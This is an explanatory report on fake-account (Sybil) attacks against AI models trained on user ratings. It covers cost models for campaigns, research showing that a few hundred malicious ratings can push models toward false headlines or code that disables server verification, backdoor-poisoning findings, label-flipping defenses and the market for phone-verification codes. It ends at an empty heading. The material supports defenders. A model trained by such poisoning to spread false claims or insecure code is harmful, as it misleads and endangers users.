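# Fake accounts and contributor weighting in the collection of user feedback for AI models

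## User feedback, fake accounts and the cost of influence

User feedback on an AI model consists of the signals people give about its answers while using it, such as giving a reply a thumbs up or keeping a suggested line of code. AI companies collect these signals and can train later versions of their models on them. Because almost anyone can sign up and rate answers, one party can use many accounts to pose as a crowd of customers and steer a model. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. They first described it in peer-to-peer networks, but it occurs wherever a system counts strangers' votes, including seller ratings on shopping sites. Some defenses limit how much one account can contribute. Others examine an account's history or behavior, or ask for evidence that a separate person is behind it. Hardly any of these defenses make the attack impossible, and most burden honest users,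 so it is useful to know how much more each one forces an attacker to spend.

### From a thumbs-up to a model update

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which kettle to buy and clicks the thumbs-up on the answer, which attaches a label to the conversation. OpenAI states in a current help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that it may train on the entire conversation, even if the person has opted out of training in general. By default it does not train on data from business accounts or from developers who use its models through the API, so the feedback it trains on comes mainly from consumer accounts.

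When a user of Anthropic's Claude models clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link between the feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback. This is good for privacy but makes it harder to limit how much a single account can contribute. Anthropic would have to apply any such limit before removing the link, or attach a weight to the rating that stays with it afterwards.

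*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers at Meta used people's "Love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They built a data set of 1 million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the reply had received a Love. On this data they trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts how likely a person is to react with Love to a given reply. They then trained the chatbot to write replies that score well on this reward model and on two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A click therefore affects the chatbot only indirectly, by changing the reward model used to train it.

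Two of the researchers' choices would matter to an attacker. They raised the share of Love reactions in the data to 10%, so each Love had more influence on training than it would have had at its original frequency. They also did little filtering and kept adversarial examples in, to keep the training simple and avoid unexpected biases. The safety predictor would presumably counteract a campaign for harmful answers, but it is much less clear that it would counteract one promoting a brand of kettle.

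Thumbs and Love reactions are explicit feedback: the user means to rate. Implicit feedback is whatever a company infers from what people do next. A good example is Cursor, an AI code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build around the start of December, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reported. The editor suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

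0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training makes the model more likely to do whatever earned a high reward, so it learns to stay quiet when acceptance is unlikely. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Nobody filled in a rating, and the system was handling over 400 million requests a day.

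The company later used a similar method for Composer, its larger coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests for regressions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor may train on prompts and editor actions when a user has turned Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. A five-hour loop leaves little time for a person to spot a campaign, and tests of general coding ability could easily miss a narrow change.

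User signals are unreliable even without an attacker. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, found that people often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs favors long answers over questions. People also click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team concluded that it should not train directly against predictions of user signals, and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers. This also limits how far fake ratings could pull the model, although the team did it for quality rather than security.

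### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model to be more likely to give the kind of answer that people rated well. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the data as a list of triples, each with a prompt x, an answer y and the feedback f. A company can train a reward model on the list, as Meta did, or adjust the AI model directly from the ratings.

There are two common ways to skip it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers with a like or a dislike, which is what a thumbs button produces. Both work with the same quantity,

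r = log(probability of the answer under the model now ÷ its probability under a frozen earlier copy)

DPO raises r for the preferred answer relative to the other answer. KTO raises it for liked answers and lowers it for disliked ones. The frozen copy limits how far a batch of ratings can move the model from where it started.

In this setting the attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the company's own model writes the answer. The attacker is therefore more restricted than in much of the earlier research on poisoned training data, which assumed an attacker who could write the answers too. The number of malicious ratings an attacker needs for a given change is called the poisoning budget. Hillel and colleagues found that a few hundred could be enough in their experiments, although many people had expected the many honest ratings to dilute a few malicious ones. The budget can be small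 because training generalizes, so ratings on one set of prompts also change the answers to prompts that nobody rated.

### One party, many identities

The name "Sybil attack" comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a Microsoft Research paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Keeping copies on five machines protects a file only if the machines belong to five different parties, not to one party posing as five.

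Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, a large system cannot in general stop one party from presenting several identities. The system could require each newcomer to use some resource, such as the computing power needed to solve a puzzle, but an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant could then pass as a hundred participants. If the system tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. The system could instead let accepted members vouch for new ones, but once an attacker controls enough identities to supply the required number of vouchers, those identities can vouch for any number of others.

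Douceur's result does not apply if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same moment, and the number of participants who must vouch for a new identity exceeds the number of dishonest ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system, and they plainly are for a consumer website. People sign up one at a time, so an attacker can solve a registration puzzle again for each fake account.

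An AI company is a central authority that can refuse or close any account, but this power alone doesn't ensure that each person has only one. If the company gives an account to every working email address, it can tell that the addresses are different but not whether the people are. It relies on email providers to be strict, and Douceur warned that systems that depend on other organizations' checks should be acutely aware of it, because a change elsewhere can remove that protection unnoticed. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

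An attacker needs to outnumber only the users who vote. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, note that in realistic recommendation systems no more than about 1% of users vote on any item. On a site with a million users, a little over 10,000 fake accounts would therefore outvote everyone else on even a popular item.

Fake accounts differ from real people who coordinate. If a cycling club asks its 5,000 members to downvote answers that call helmets optional, and they all do, the company receives 5,000 ratings from 5,000 people. The company may still decide that the result is unrepresentative, but that is a judgment about whose opinion should shape the model, which no identity check can settle. Paid raters fall between the two cases, because they are real people who may each have only one account, but their ratings express the opinion of whoever is paying them. *Exploring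 and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of the public model ranking Chatbot Arena, acknowledges that a rich attacker could hire many real users and avoid detection altogether.

### A weighted total and a price

Most of the defenses come down to changes in how a system adds up ratings. Write the result as

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here k is the number of accounts, and sᵢ is the sum of account i's ratings, with +1 for a thumbs up, −1 for a thumbs down, and at most m ratings counted per account (the per-user cap). The system multiplies each account's feedback by its contributor weight wᵢ. If every weight is 1 and there is no cap, T is the number of thumbs up minus the number of thumbs down.

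This is close to literally true for a leaderboard or a poll, but it is a simplification for a trained model. A training method such as KTO averages over examples, so a company can also multiply each example by a weight, but doubling a rating's weight doesn't necessarily double its effect on what the model writes.

The attacker's side of the ledger follows a cost model from the Chatbot Arena study, slightly generalized:

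C = ⌈N ÷ m⌉ × a + N × b + F

C is the total cost of the attack, and N is the poisoning budget. If each account can contribute at most m ratings, the attacker needs ⌈N ÷ m⌉ accounts, where the brackets mean "round up". The price of one account is a. The price of each action is b, which should include all the costs of producing one usable rating, including attempts discarded because the model did not give the desired answer. F is the fixed cost of preparation, such as writing the software.

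The numbers in this example are invented. Two thousand honest users have each rated one answer that recommends a certain brand of kettle, 500 up and 1,500 down, so T = −1,000. The manufacturer wants to bring the total to zero, which takes 1,000 thumbs up. An account costs $1, a rating costs 1 cent, and preparation costs $100. With no cap, one account can submit all the ratings, and the attack costs 1 + 10 + 100 = $111. With a cap of 10 ratings per account, the manufacturer needs 100 accounts and pays $210. The cap does not affect the honest users, who submit only one rating each.

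| Defense | Term that changes | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $111 |
| Cap of 10 ratings per account | m falls to 10 | $210 |
| Cap, and a bot check on every rating | b rises to 10 cents | $300 |
| Cap, and detection that removes half the fake accounts | N doubles to 2,000 | $320 |
| Cap, and a weight of 0.1 for new accounts | N rises to 10,000 | $1,200 |
| Cap, and a credential that is hard to get in bulk | a rises to $20 | $2,110 |

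A bot check is a test meant to admit people and stop programs. The credential in the last row could be a phone number, a paid subscription or a proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system. Real account prices vary a great deal by country and service, and how much each defense changes them has to be measured. The table omits F because defenders have little control over it. The Chatbot Arena study treats F as more or less fixed and recommends working on the other two terms.

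Credentials have an attractive asymmetry. An honest user needs one phone number and usually has one already, whereas the attacker needs a hundred.

The $1,200 estimate for down-weighting new accounts is too high, though, because attackers adapt by finding the cheapest way around a defense. If somebody sells older accounts with full weight for $5 each, the manufacturer needs only 100 of them, and the total drops to $500 + $10 + $100 = $610. Running accounts harmlessly until they gain age or trust, for later use or sale, is called account farming.

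Any defense can err by counting fake users or by discounting real ones. Mohaisen and Kim observe that nearly all Sybil defenses make both errors, with centralized certification as the exception, and they treat missed fakes as the error to minimize. For user feedback that seems too one-sided, because honest users normally far outnumber fake ones and even a careful detector will wrongly flag many of them. If a detector catches 90 of the manufacturer's 100 accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the 2,000 honest users, it flags 100 real people, more than the number of fakes it catches.

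Discounting real users can also help the attacker. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 honest accounts are new and give up and down ratings in the same proportion as the rest. Weighting new accounts at 0.1 shrinks the honest total from −1,000 to −820. A manufacturer whose farmed accounts carry full weight then needs 18% fewer ratings to cancel that total.

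## How few ratings can change a model: the MIT feedback experiments

The kettle manufacturer in the invented example could work out its poisoning budget by subtraction. Finding the budget for a trained model requires training one on a mixture of honest and malicious ratings and testing how it answers afterwards. *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research (revised 2026), reports this experiment for an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers.

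### Making a rating count

A thumbs up can reinforce only an answer that the model has given, and it changes nothing if the model already gives that answer every time. The attacker therefore writes prompts that make the unwanted answer, such as a claim that an invented animal exists, about as likely as the normal one, and gives a thumbs up whenever the unwanted one appears.

A simplified calculation shows why an even split works best. Suppose the model picks between just two answers and gives the unwanted one with probability p. The attacker can then reward that answer in a fraction p of attempts. Each reward pushes the model toward the answer in proportion to 1 − p, the room the answer has left to grow. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

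p × (1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 it is about 25 times smaller. The attacker can also give a thumbs down when the normal answer appears, which adds the same amount again, so at an even split every attempt is useful.

Getting close to an even split was easy. GPT-5 gave the unwanted answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the small model used for most of the results, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. An attacker who uses only the thumbs up would need a little over two attempts per usable rating on GPT-5, which roughly doubles b in the cost formula but hardly makes the attack impractical. The team tested GPT-5 only on this step and did not train it.

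The prompts also have to resemble the questions other people will ask, or the change will not affect the answers those people get. The attack worked better when the team added the target question itself to each prompt.

### 200 malicious ratings among 2,000

Most of the experiments used 2,000 training examples, 200 of them malicious. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public data set of rated answers, and stood in for feedback from honest users. The team also simulated the attacker's clicks by assembling the conversations and assigning the ratings by rule. It then trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, which needs only likes and dislikes. A training run took less than an hour on one H100 chip.

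The simulated attacker promoted false descriptions of an invented animal, false but plausible financial headlines (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500), and code that switches off the check that a program has reached the genuine server. The team tested for each with multiple-choice questions that offered the attacker's answer next to a normal one, and with open-ended questions, whose answers GPT-4o judged.

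| What the attacker promoted | Malicious ratings | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the target question added | Back to normal |
| False headline | 200 of 2,000 | 34% before, 81% after | Back to normal |
| False headline, diluted | 100 of 10,100 | 34% before, 73% after | – |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% after | 60% after |
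| False facts, much larger attack | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% after |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

Choosing at random between two options would give about 50%, so the 51% result means the model went from nearly always rejecting the invented animal to having no clear preference. It favored the false claim only in the version with the target question added.

For a large provider, the diluted headline is the most worrying result in the table. The attacker supplied about 1% of the data, yet the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% without any malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones concern other things and do little to counteract them.

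That seems plausible, but it also points to a gap in the test. The clean ratings came from a general-purpose data set, and few of them can have been about the stock market. A real provider might have thousands of honest users who ask about the same share index and give the false headline a thumbs down, but the experiment did not include such users.

The insecure code attack is the most realistic of the successful attacks, because people ask coding assistants to write code rather than to choose between two versions. None of the attacks noticeably lowered the model's scores on a short version of a standard knowledge test.

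### Where the attack mostly failed

When the team asked openly about the invented animal or the financial news, the attacked model answered as it had before the attack. The team tried data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with malicious shares of 10% to 40%, or up to 2,000 malicious ratings, and the false facts still did not appear in the answers. They appeared only in a preliminary experiment in which the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, and in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues assume that enough malicious ratings would eventually override what the model learned earlier, but one preliminary result is weak evidence for that.

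Preference tuning can teach a model a false fact. The team also put the false claim directly into the training data as a well-rated answer to the plain question, which a user cannot do. With malicious examples again making up 10% of 2,000, the model repeated the claim in 93% of open-ended answers. Ordinary users are probably less effective at planting the claim because they have to use contrived prompts. The model then learns to favor the claim in a setting where it is already likely, and a multiple-choice question resembles that setting much more than an open question does.

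The attack on code may have been easier because it strengthened something the model could already do. Hillel and colleagues think this is simpler than replacing what a model has learned with something new. If they are right, it should be easier to make a chatbot favor one of several kettles it already recommends than to make it recommend a kettle that does not exist, but they did not test product recommendations.

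The attack was also much weaker under DPO, at 11% against 51% or 65% with KTO, although the paper calls the two sets of results comparable. A likely reason for the weaker effect is that DPO rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between two answers, which training can do by making the rejected answer rarer while the preferred one stays rare.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Its attack used DPO to give models a negative stance toward AI that appeared whenever the topic came up. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, it succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The models learned to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote. DPO is not a reliable defense, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a small model that handles both images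 and text used an 8% poisoning rate and remained effective through five passes of DPO training.

### Poisoned documents and poisoned ratings

The diluted headline fits a finding about pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

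The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The same was true of fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the attack still needed about the same number of poisoned ones. They got the same result with GPT-3.5, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

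Ratings, too, can teach a model a narrow, consistent lesson that survives dilution by data about other things. But the figure of 250 does not carry over to ratings, because Souly and colleagues' attacker writes the poisoned text. In the MIT experiments, writing the training examples directly gave 93% in open-ended answers, whereas rating the model's own answers gave almost nothing for the same kind of claim. Honest data also never contradicts what a model learns about a trigger phrase. An attacker who wants to influence ordinary customers cannot expect them to type such a phrase, and has to change the answers to questions that honest users also ask and rate.

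It is less clear which of the two lasts longer. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through. Ratings enter late in training, so less training follows that could weaken their effect, at least until the next round of honest feedback. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors (behaviors hidden behind a trigger).

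The number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data only when the attacker wants something narrow. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text in general when part of its pretraining data is corrupt, and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupt share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more bad data as the data set grows.

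There is even a theoretical result about preference data that seems to contradict the diluted headline. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who adds malicious comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the data set. A formula in the same paper by Yang and colleagues suggests how both could be right. It covers a simplified model trained with DPO and an attacker who reverses existing comparisons, and it puts the number of reversals at no less than

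G ÷ (2β)

Here β is a training setting, and G measures how strongly the honest comparisons combined pull the model away from what the attacker wants. Honest ratings on unrelated topics should add almost nothing to G, but honest ratings that contradict the attacker add up. On this reading, an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of malicious ratings to teach the model a false claim about an animal nobody has heard of, but needs more to make it recommend a particular kettle as more honest people rate kettles.

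### Reversing comparisons

Researchers call this kind of attack label flipping. The attacker reverses the outcome of a comparison, so training treats the worse answer as the better one. A user who deliberately picks the worse of two answers has the same effect on that comparison.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the smallest number of comparisons an attacker must flip, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, to achieve a given effect. They started from an existing attack that makes a model write longer answers by flipping 5% of the comparisons. A reward model scores answers using a limited number of features (between 3,072 and 5,120 for the models they used). When there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can have the same effect on the scores, and the attacker can choose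 the smallest set.

The method saved more flips on larger data sets. It saved none on 3,820 comparisons, 8% to 13% on 73,907, and 20% to 30% on 160,800. With the smallest model on the largest data set, the attacker needed 30% fewer flips, but the increase in answer length also fell, from 55% to 27%. Even then the attack took about 5,600 flips. It probably took thousands rather than hundreds because making every answer longer is a broad change.

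Yang and colleagues report much smaller numbers of flips, 7 among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401. However, they built each test around a target that they knew this many flips could reach. The results therefore show that their algorithms can find the right comparisons to flip, but not that seven flips would achieve anything a real attacker wants.

Both papers also assume that the attacker can look through the whole data set and pick the most useful comparisons. A chatbot's users see only their own conversations, so they would presumably need more comparisons.

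In October 2026 the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, used this mathematics for a defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In their simplified model, a flip matters more when the two answers are very different. A company can calculate that difference without knowing which comparisons are malicious, then drop the K comparisons with the largest differences before training, where K is the most flips it expects.

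They tested this defense with 30% of 160,000 comparisons flipped. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, dropping suspicious ones cut the deviation between the trained model and an unattacked one from 0.155 to 0.018, where 0 means identical. When the attacker aimed for a particular outcome, dropping suspicious comparisons reduced the deviation by only 9.3% compared with a standard penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Giving suspicious comparisons less weight instead of dropping them helped less in both cases.

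The defense does not distinguish honest comparisons from malicious ones, so it discards a lot of good feedback if K is too high, and its guarantee fails if K is too low. Yang and colleagues found that for small attacks, losing this feedback can do more harm than the attack would have done. This is a problem because a campaign against a large provider would be small in this sense. *TPO* (2026), which presents another defense, likewise covers attacks that flip between 10% and 40% of the comparisons.

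### Against millions of ratings

Meta built its reward model from 1 million examples. In a data set of that size, the 200 malicious ratings from the MIT experiments would make up 0.02%, and even 5,000 would make up 0.5%. If the number of malicious ratings still matters more than their share at this scale, a provider cannot rely on its honest majority to outweigh a narrow campaign, especially on a topic that few honest users rate. This is an extrapolation, because Hillel and colleagues diluted their malicious ratings with at most 10,000 clean ones, and the largest fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues had 100,000 clean examples.

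Collecting more ratings does help a provider that trains on only a sample of them. If it receives 10 million ratings and picks 1 million at random, only one malicious rating in ten enters the training data, so the attacker has to submit 2,000 to get 200 in. The N in the cost formula has to count all 2,000. A provider that over-samples rare topics or rare reactions would lose some of this advantage.

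One determined person could submit even 2,000 ratings from a single account, unless the provider limits how much each user can contribute.

No publicly known test has shown that ratings from ordinary accounts can plant a chosen claim or habit in a commercial model. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack, but they trained only small open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. Their training methods adjusted the model directly from the ratings. In a system like Meta's, the malicious signal would have to get through a separate reward model, compete with other training goals, and work on a model far larger than 7 billion parameters. A provider could test the attack by adding a few hundred marked ratings to its own data and training a trial model on them, but no provider is known to have published such a result.

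## The price of a fake account: the market for phone verification

If a provider counts only one rating from each account, the 200 malicious ratings in the MIT experiments require 200 accounts. Many online services text a code to a phone number before they open an account. An attacker can buy these codes from specialized sellers, and the price of a code gives a first real estimate of *a*, the price of one account in the cost formula.

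### From SIM card to finished account

The sellers first buy pay-as-you-go SIM cards in bulk and plug them into SIM banks (also called SIM boxes), which keep dozens of cards connected to the mobile network without a phone for each one. The cards may travel a long way before this. Stop Scams UK's *Industry collaboration burns down SIM-based fraud route* reports that, after a box of UK SIM cards was seized on the border of Thailand, Britain's National Crime Agency learned that criminals were diverting UK cards.

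A customer then rents a number for a single sign-up. The kettle manufacturer, for example, picks a country and a service from the seller's list, pays, and types the number into the sign-up form. The service texts a code to that number, the SIM bank receives it, and the seller's software forwards it to the manufacturer. The seller can then rent the same number to someone who wants an account on another service. Anton Dek, who co-led a study of this market, says in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card from codes in high demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest.

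Software can repeat the sign-up hundreds of times. It routes its traffic through mobile networks to hide where the sign-ups come from. Each account may also need an email address and a solved bot check. Some small sellers create accounts by hand and farm them, and others broker existing accounts. Large sellers take bulk orders and have customer support.

Companies that provide phone services to businesses rent out virtual numbers, which don't need a SIM card, by the thousand and usually cheaply. Dek explains that these numbers often carry metadata identifying the company behind them, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM or an eSIM from an ordinary carrier is much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's. Some numbers do belong to normal customers. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* describes a code seller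 that relied on infected phones.

Blocking virtual and temporary numbers also hurts honest users. ChinaTechNews' *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), a repost from The i Paper, reports that thousands of Britons use temporary numbers to protect their privacy on shopping and dating sites.

### The Cambridge index

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks daily prices of these codes for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. A script collects the price and the number of codes in stock for each combination of country and platform. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the averages are weighted by stock, so a price counts for more when more codes are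 available at that price.

The University of Cambridge says the index uses data from four vendors at any one time, although the figure on the methodology page is five. The Jerusalem Post names the four in the published study as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. SMSPVA objected to its business being called a gray market and said that it operates legally and serves testers, marketers and people who worry about their personal data.

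These were the average prices of one code between July 2024 and July 2025:

| Country | Average over platforms | Platform | Average over countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. A US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, the study's senior author, suggested that codes for WhatsApp may cost more because the platform vets accounts more strictly.

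With a cap of 10 ratings per account, the kettle manufacturer paid $210 for its attack, including 100 accounts at an assumed $1 each. If the verification code were the only cost of an account, the attack would cost $136 at the US price, $120 at the UK price and $603 at the Japanese price. The manufacturer would choose Japanese accounts only if they had extra value to it.

The country can matter before an election. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a Telegram account rose by an average of 12% and that of a WhatsApp account by 15%. Facebook and Instagram prices showed no such link. The researchers explain that people on messaging apps can see one another's phone numbers, so an influence campaign needs local ones, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American politics without most readers noticing.

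Ratings of a chatbot are more like the Facebook case, because other users never see who rated an answer. The provider can see which country a phone number comes from, though, and could give less weight to accounts from countries where numbers are cheap. But Britain is one of those countries, so this would discount the opinions of many real people while raising an attacker's costs by only a few dollars.

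The index also tracks the price of verification codes for OpenAI accounts, but the University of Cambridge's summary gives no average for them. For most of the large platforms it lists, apart from the messaging apps, a code costs between 8 and 12 cents on average. Codes for an AI service that vets phone numbers no more strictly probably cost about the same.

A provider could make its verification codes more expensive for attackers by relying on a stricter company's checks. OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* lists 12 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, where people can verify a number through WhatsApp instead of by text message. An attacker would need a number with a working WhatsApp account if WhatsApp were the only option, but can use whichever method is cheaper if text messages also work.

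### What a list price leaves out

The Cambridge team bought verification codes to test whether they worked. When it tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The team attributes much of the difference to whether the vendors used virtual or physical SIMs.

A cheap code that usually fails can therefore cost more than an expensive one. If a vendor charges for every attempt, the cost of getting one account through is, on average,

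price of a code ÷ share of attempts that succeed

At the average US price of 26 cents, a successful verification costs an average of $1.24 with a success rate of 21% and 29 cents with a success rate of 90%. Refunds for failed codes would narrow the gap, but according to Dek, some platforms also ban the internet address behind a failed registration, so the attacker has to find another one.

An account that passes phone verification can still be closed later. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users by technical and behavioral signals. If a provider closes half of an attacker's accounts before their ratings enter a training run, each remaining account costs the attacker twice as much. This survival rate, which a price index cannot measure, could easily matter more to a campaign against an AI model than whether the code cost 10 cents or 26.

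The list price also covers only a code for opening a new account. The index does not track the premium for an aged account, so it cannot show how much more an attacker would pay under a rule that favors older accounts.

The list price may overstate what an attacker has to pay, because an attacker can rent votes from someone who already owns accounts. COTSI cites a 2022 NATO-affiliated study in which €10 bought 10,000 likes on social media, or a tenth of a cent each. No seller could open a new account for every like at that price, so sellers must be using each account many times, probably for many customers. The same business model would work for ratings of AI answers if the demand existed. A per-user cap would make rented ratings more expensive, because all of a seller's customers would have to share each account's allowance.

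### Several accounts on one number

Sellers spread the cost of a card over many platforms, but an attacker may also be able to register several accounts on one platform with the same number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this lowers the cost of an attack. Suppose a number costs K and can support n accounts, and each account has further costs c that cannot be shared, such as an email address. The cost per account is then

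K + c if every account has its own number

K ÷ n + c if n accounts share each number

A defender who assumes the first when the attacker pays the second will overestimate the cost of an attack. If only one kind of number is on sale and c is negligible, the estimate can be up to n times the actual cost.

Maleki and colleagues took their prices from *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), a study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues. It is old, but Maleki's team knew of no other peer-reviewed study with all the necessary prices for one system. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents, while SIM cards bought in bulk cost between 14 and 42 cents each. An email address and a solved bot check together added 0.57 cents per account.

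Thomas and colleagues also found that 58% of abusive accounts were on phone numbers that supported five or more accounts. Maleki and colleagues therefore assumed five accounts per SIM card, which gives:

| How the attacker verifies accounts | Calculation | Cost per account | Cost of 60 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code each | $0.14 + $0.0057 | $0.1457 | $8.74 |
| Five accounts on a 42-cent SIM | $0.42 ÷ 5 + $0.0057 | $0.0897 | $5.38 |
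| Five accounts on a 14-cent SIM | $0.14 ÷ 5 + $0.0057 | $0.0337 | $2.02 |

A defender who assumed one phone number per account would overestimate the cost by a factor of 1.6 with the expensive SIM ($0.1457 ÷ $0.0897) and 4.3 with the cheap one. The true factor could have been higher, because five accounts per number was a lower bound on what Thomas and colleagues observed, not Google's limit.

Market prices at the time were consistent with this. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, while making one with its own number cost 14.57 cents. Sellers could hardly have made money at that price unless they were sharing numbers between accounts or had a cheaper source of them. Maleki and colleagues say the prices do not establish which.

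They then compared ways of making the attack more expensive, assuming that the attacker wants 60 accounts, SIM cards cost 42 cents, and the attacker switches to the cheapest method after each change.

| Change | Added cost for the attacker | Added cost for an honest user | Defender's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.62 times |
| Codes cost 1 cent more | $0 | $0.01 | 1.74 times |
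| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | $0.12 | $0 | 1.59 times |
| Every account costs 1 cent more | $0.60 | $0.01 | 1.56 times |
| Limit of four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 | 1.32 times |
| Limit of three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 | None |

Raising the price of codes doesn't affect this attacker, who uses SIM cards. In the model, it affects only the honest user, who needs one account and buys the cheapest verification available. A limit of three accounts per number works much better. Three accounts on a 42-cent SIM card cost 14 cents each, the same as a code, so putting several accounts on one card no longer saves money. If SIM cards cost 14 cents, the limit would have to be one account per number to have the same effect.

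Few honest people buy codes, since most already have a phone. The problem is more realistic when a provider stops accepting internet numbers, because someone who has only an internet number must then buy a SIM card, while an attacker who was already using SIM cards pays nothing extra. The limit could also turn away a family that shares one phone or a person who keeps separate accounts for home and work. Maleki and colleagues did not model these effects.

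They also repeated the calculation with the Cambridge index's code prices for the US and the UK, keeping the old figures for everything else. The overestimate ranged from 1.18 to 4.32 times. Removing it would require limiting each phone number to one account in the US, and to between one and four in the UK, depending on the price of a SIM card. Google says it limits accounts per phone number but does not publish the limit.

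However, even under the strictest limit, an attacker pays only the price of a code for each account. In the model, 60 accounts still cost $8.74 under the limit of three. A limit at one company also cannot stop a seller from using the same card at hundreds of others. Maleki and colleagues leave this kind of sharing for future work. A card that earns 10 cents at each of 160 services brings in $16, so a code can cost far less than the card.

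### Paying people to solve bot checks

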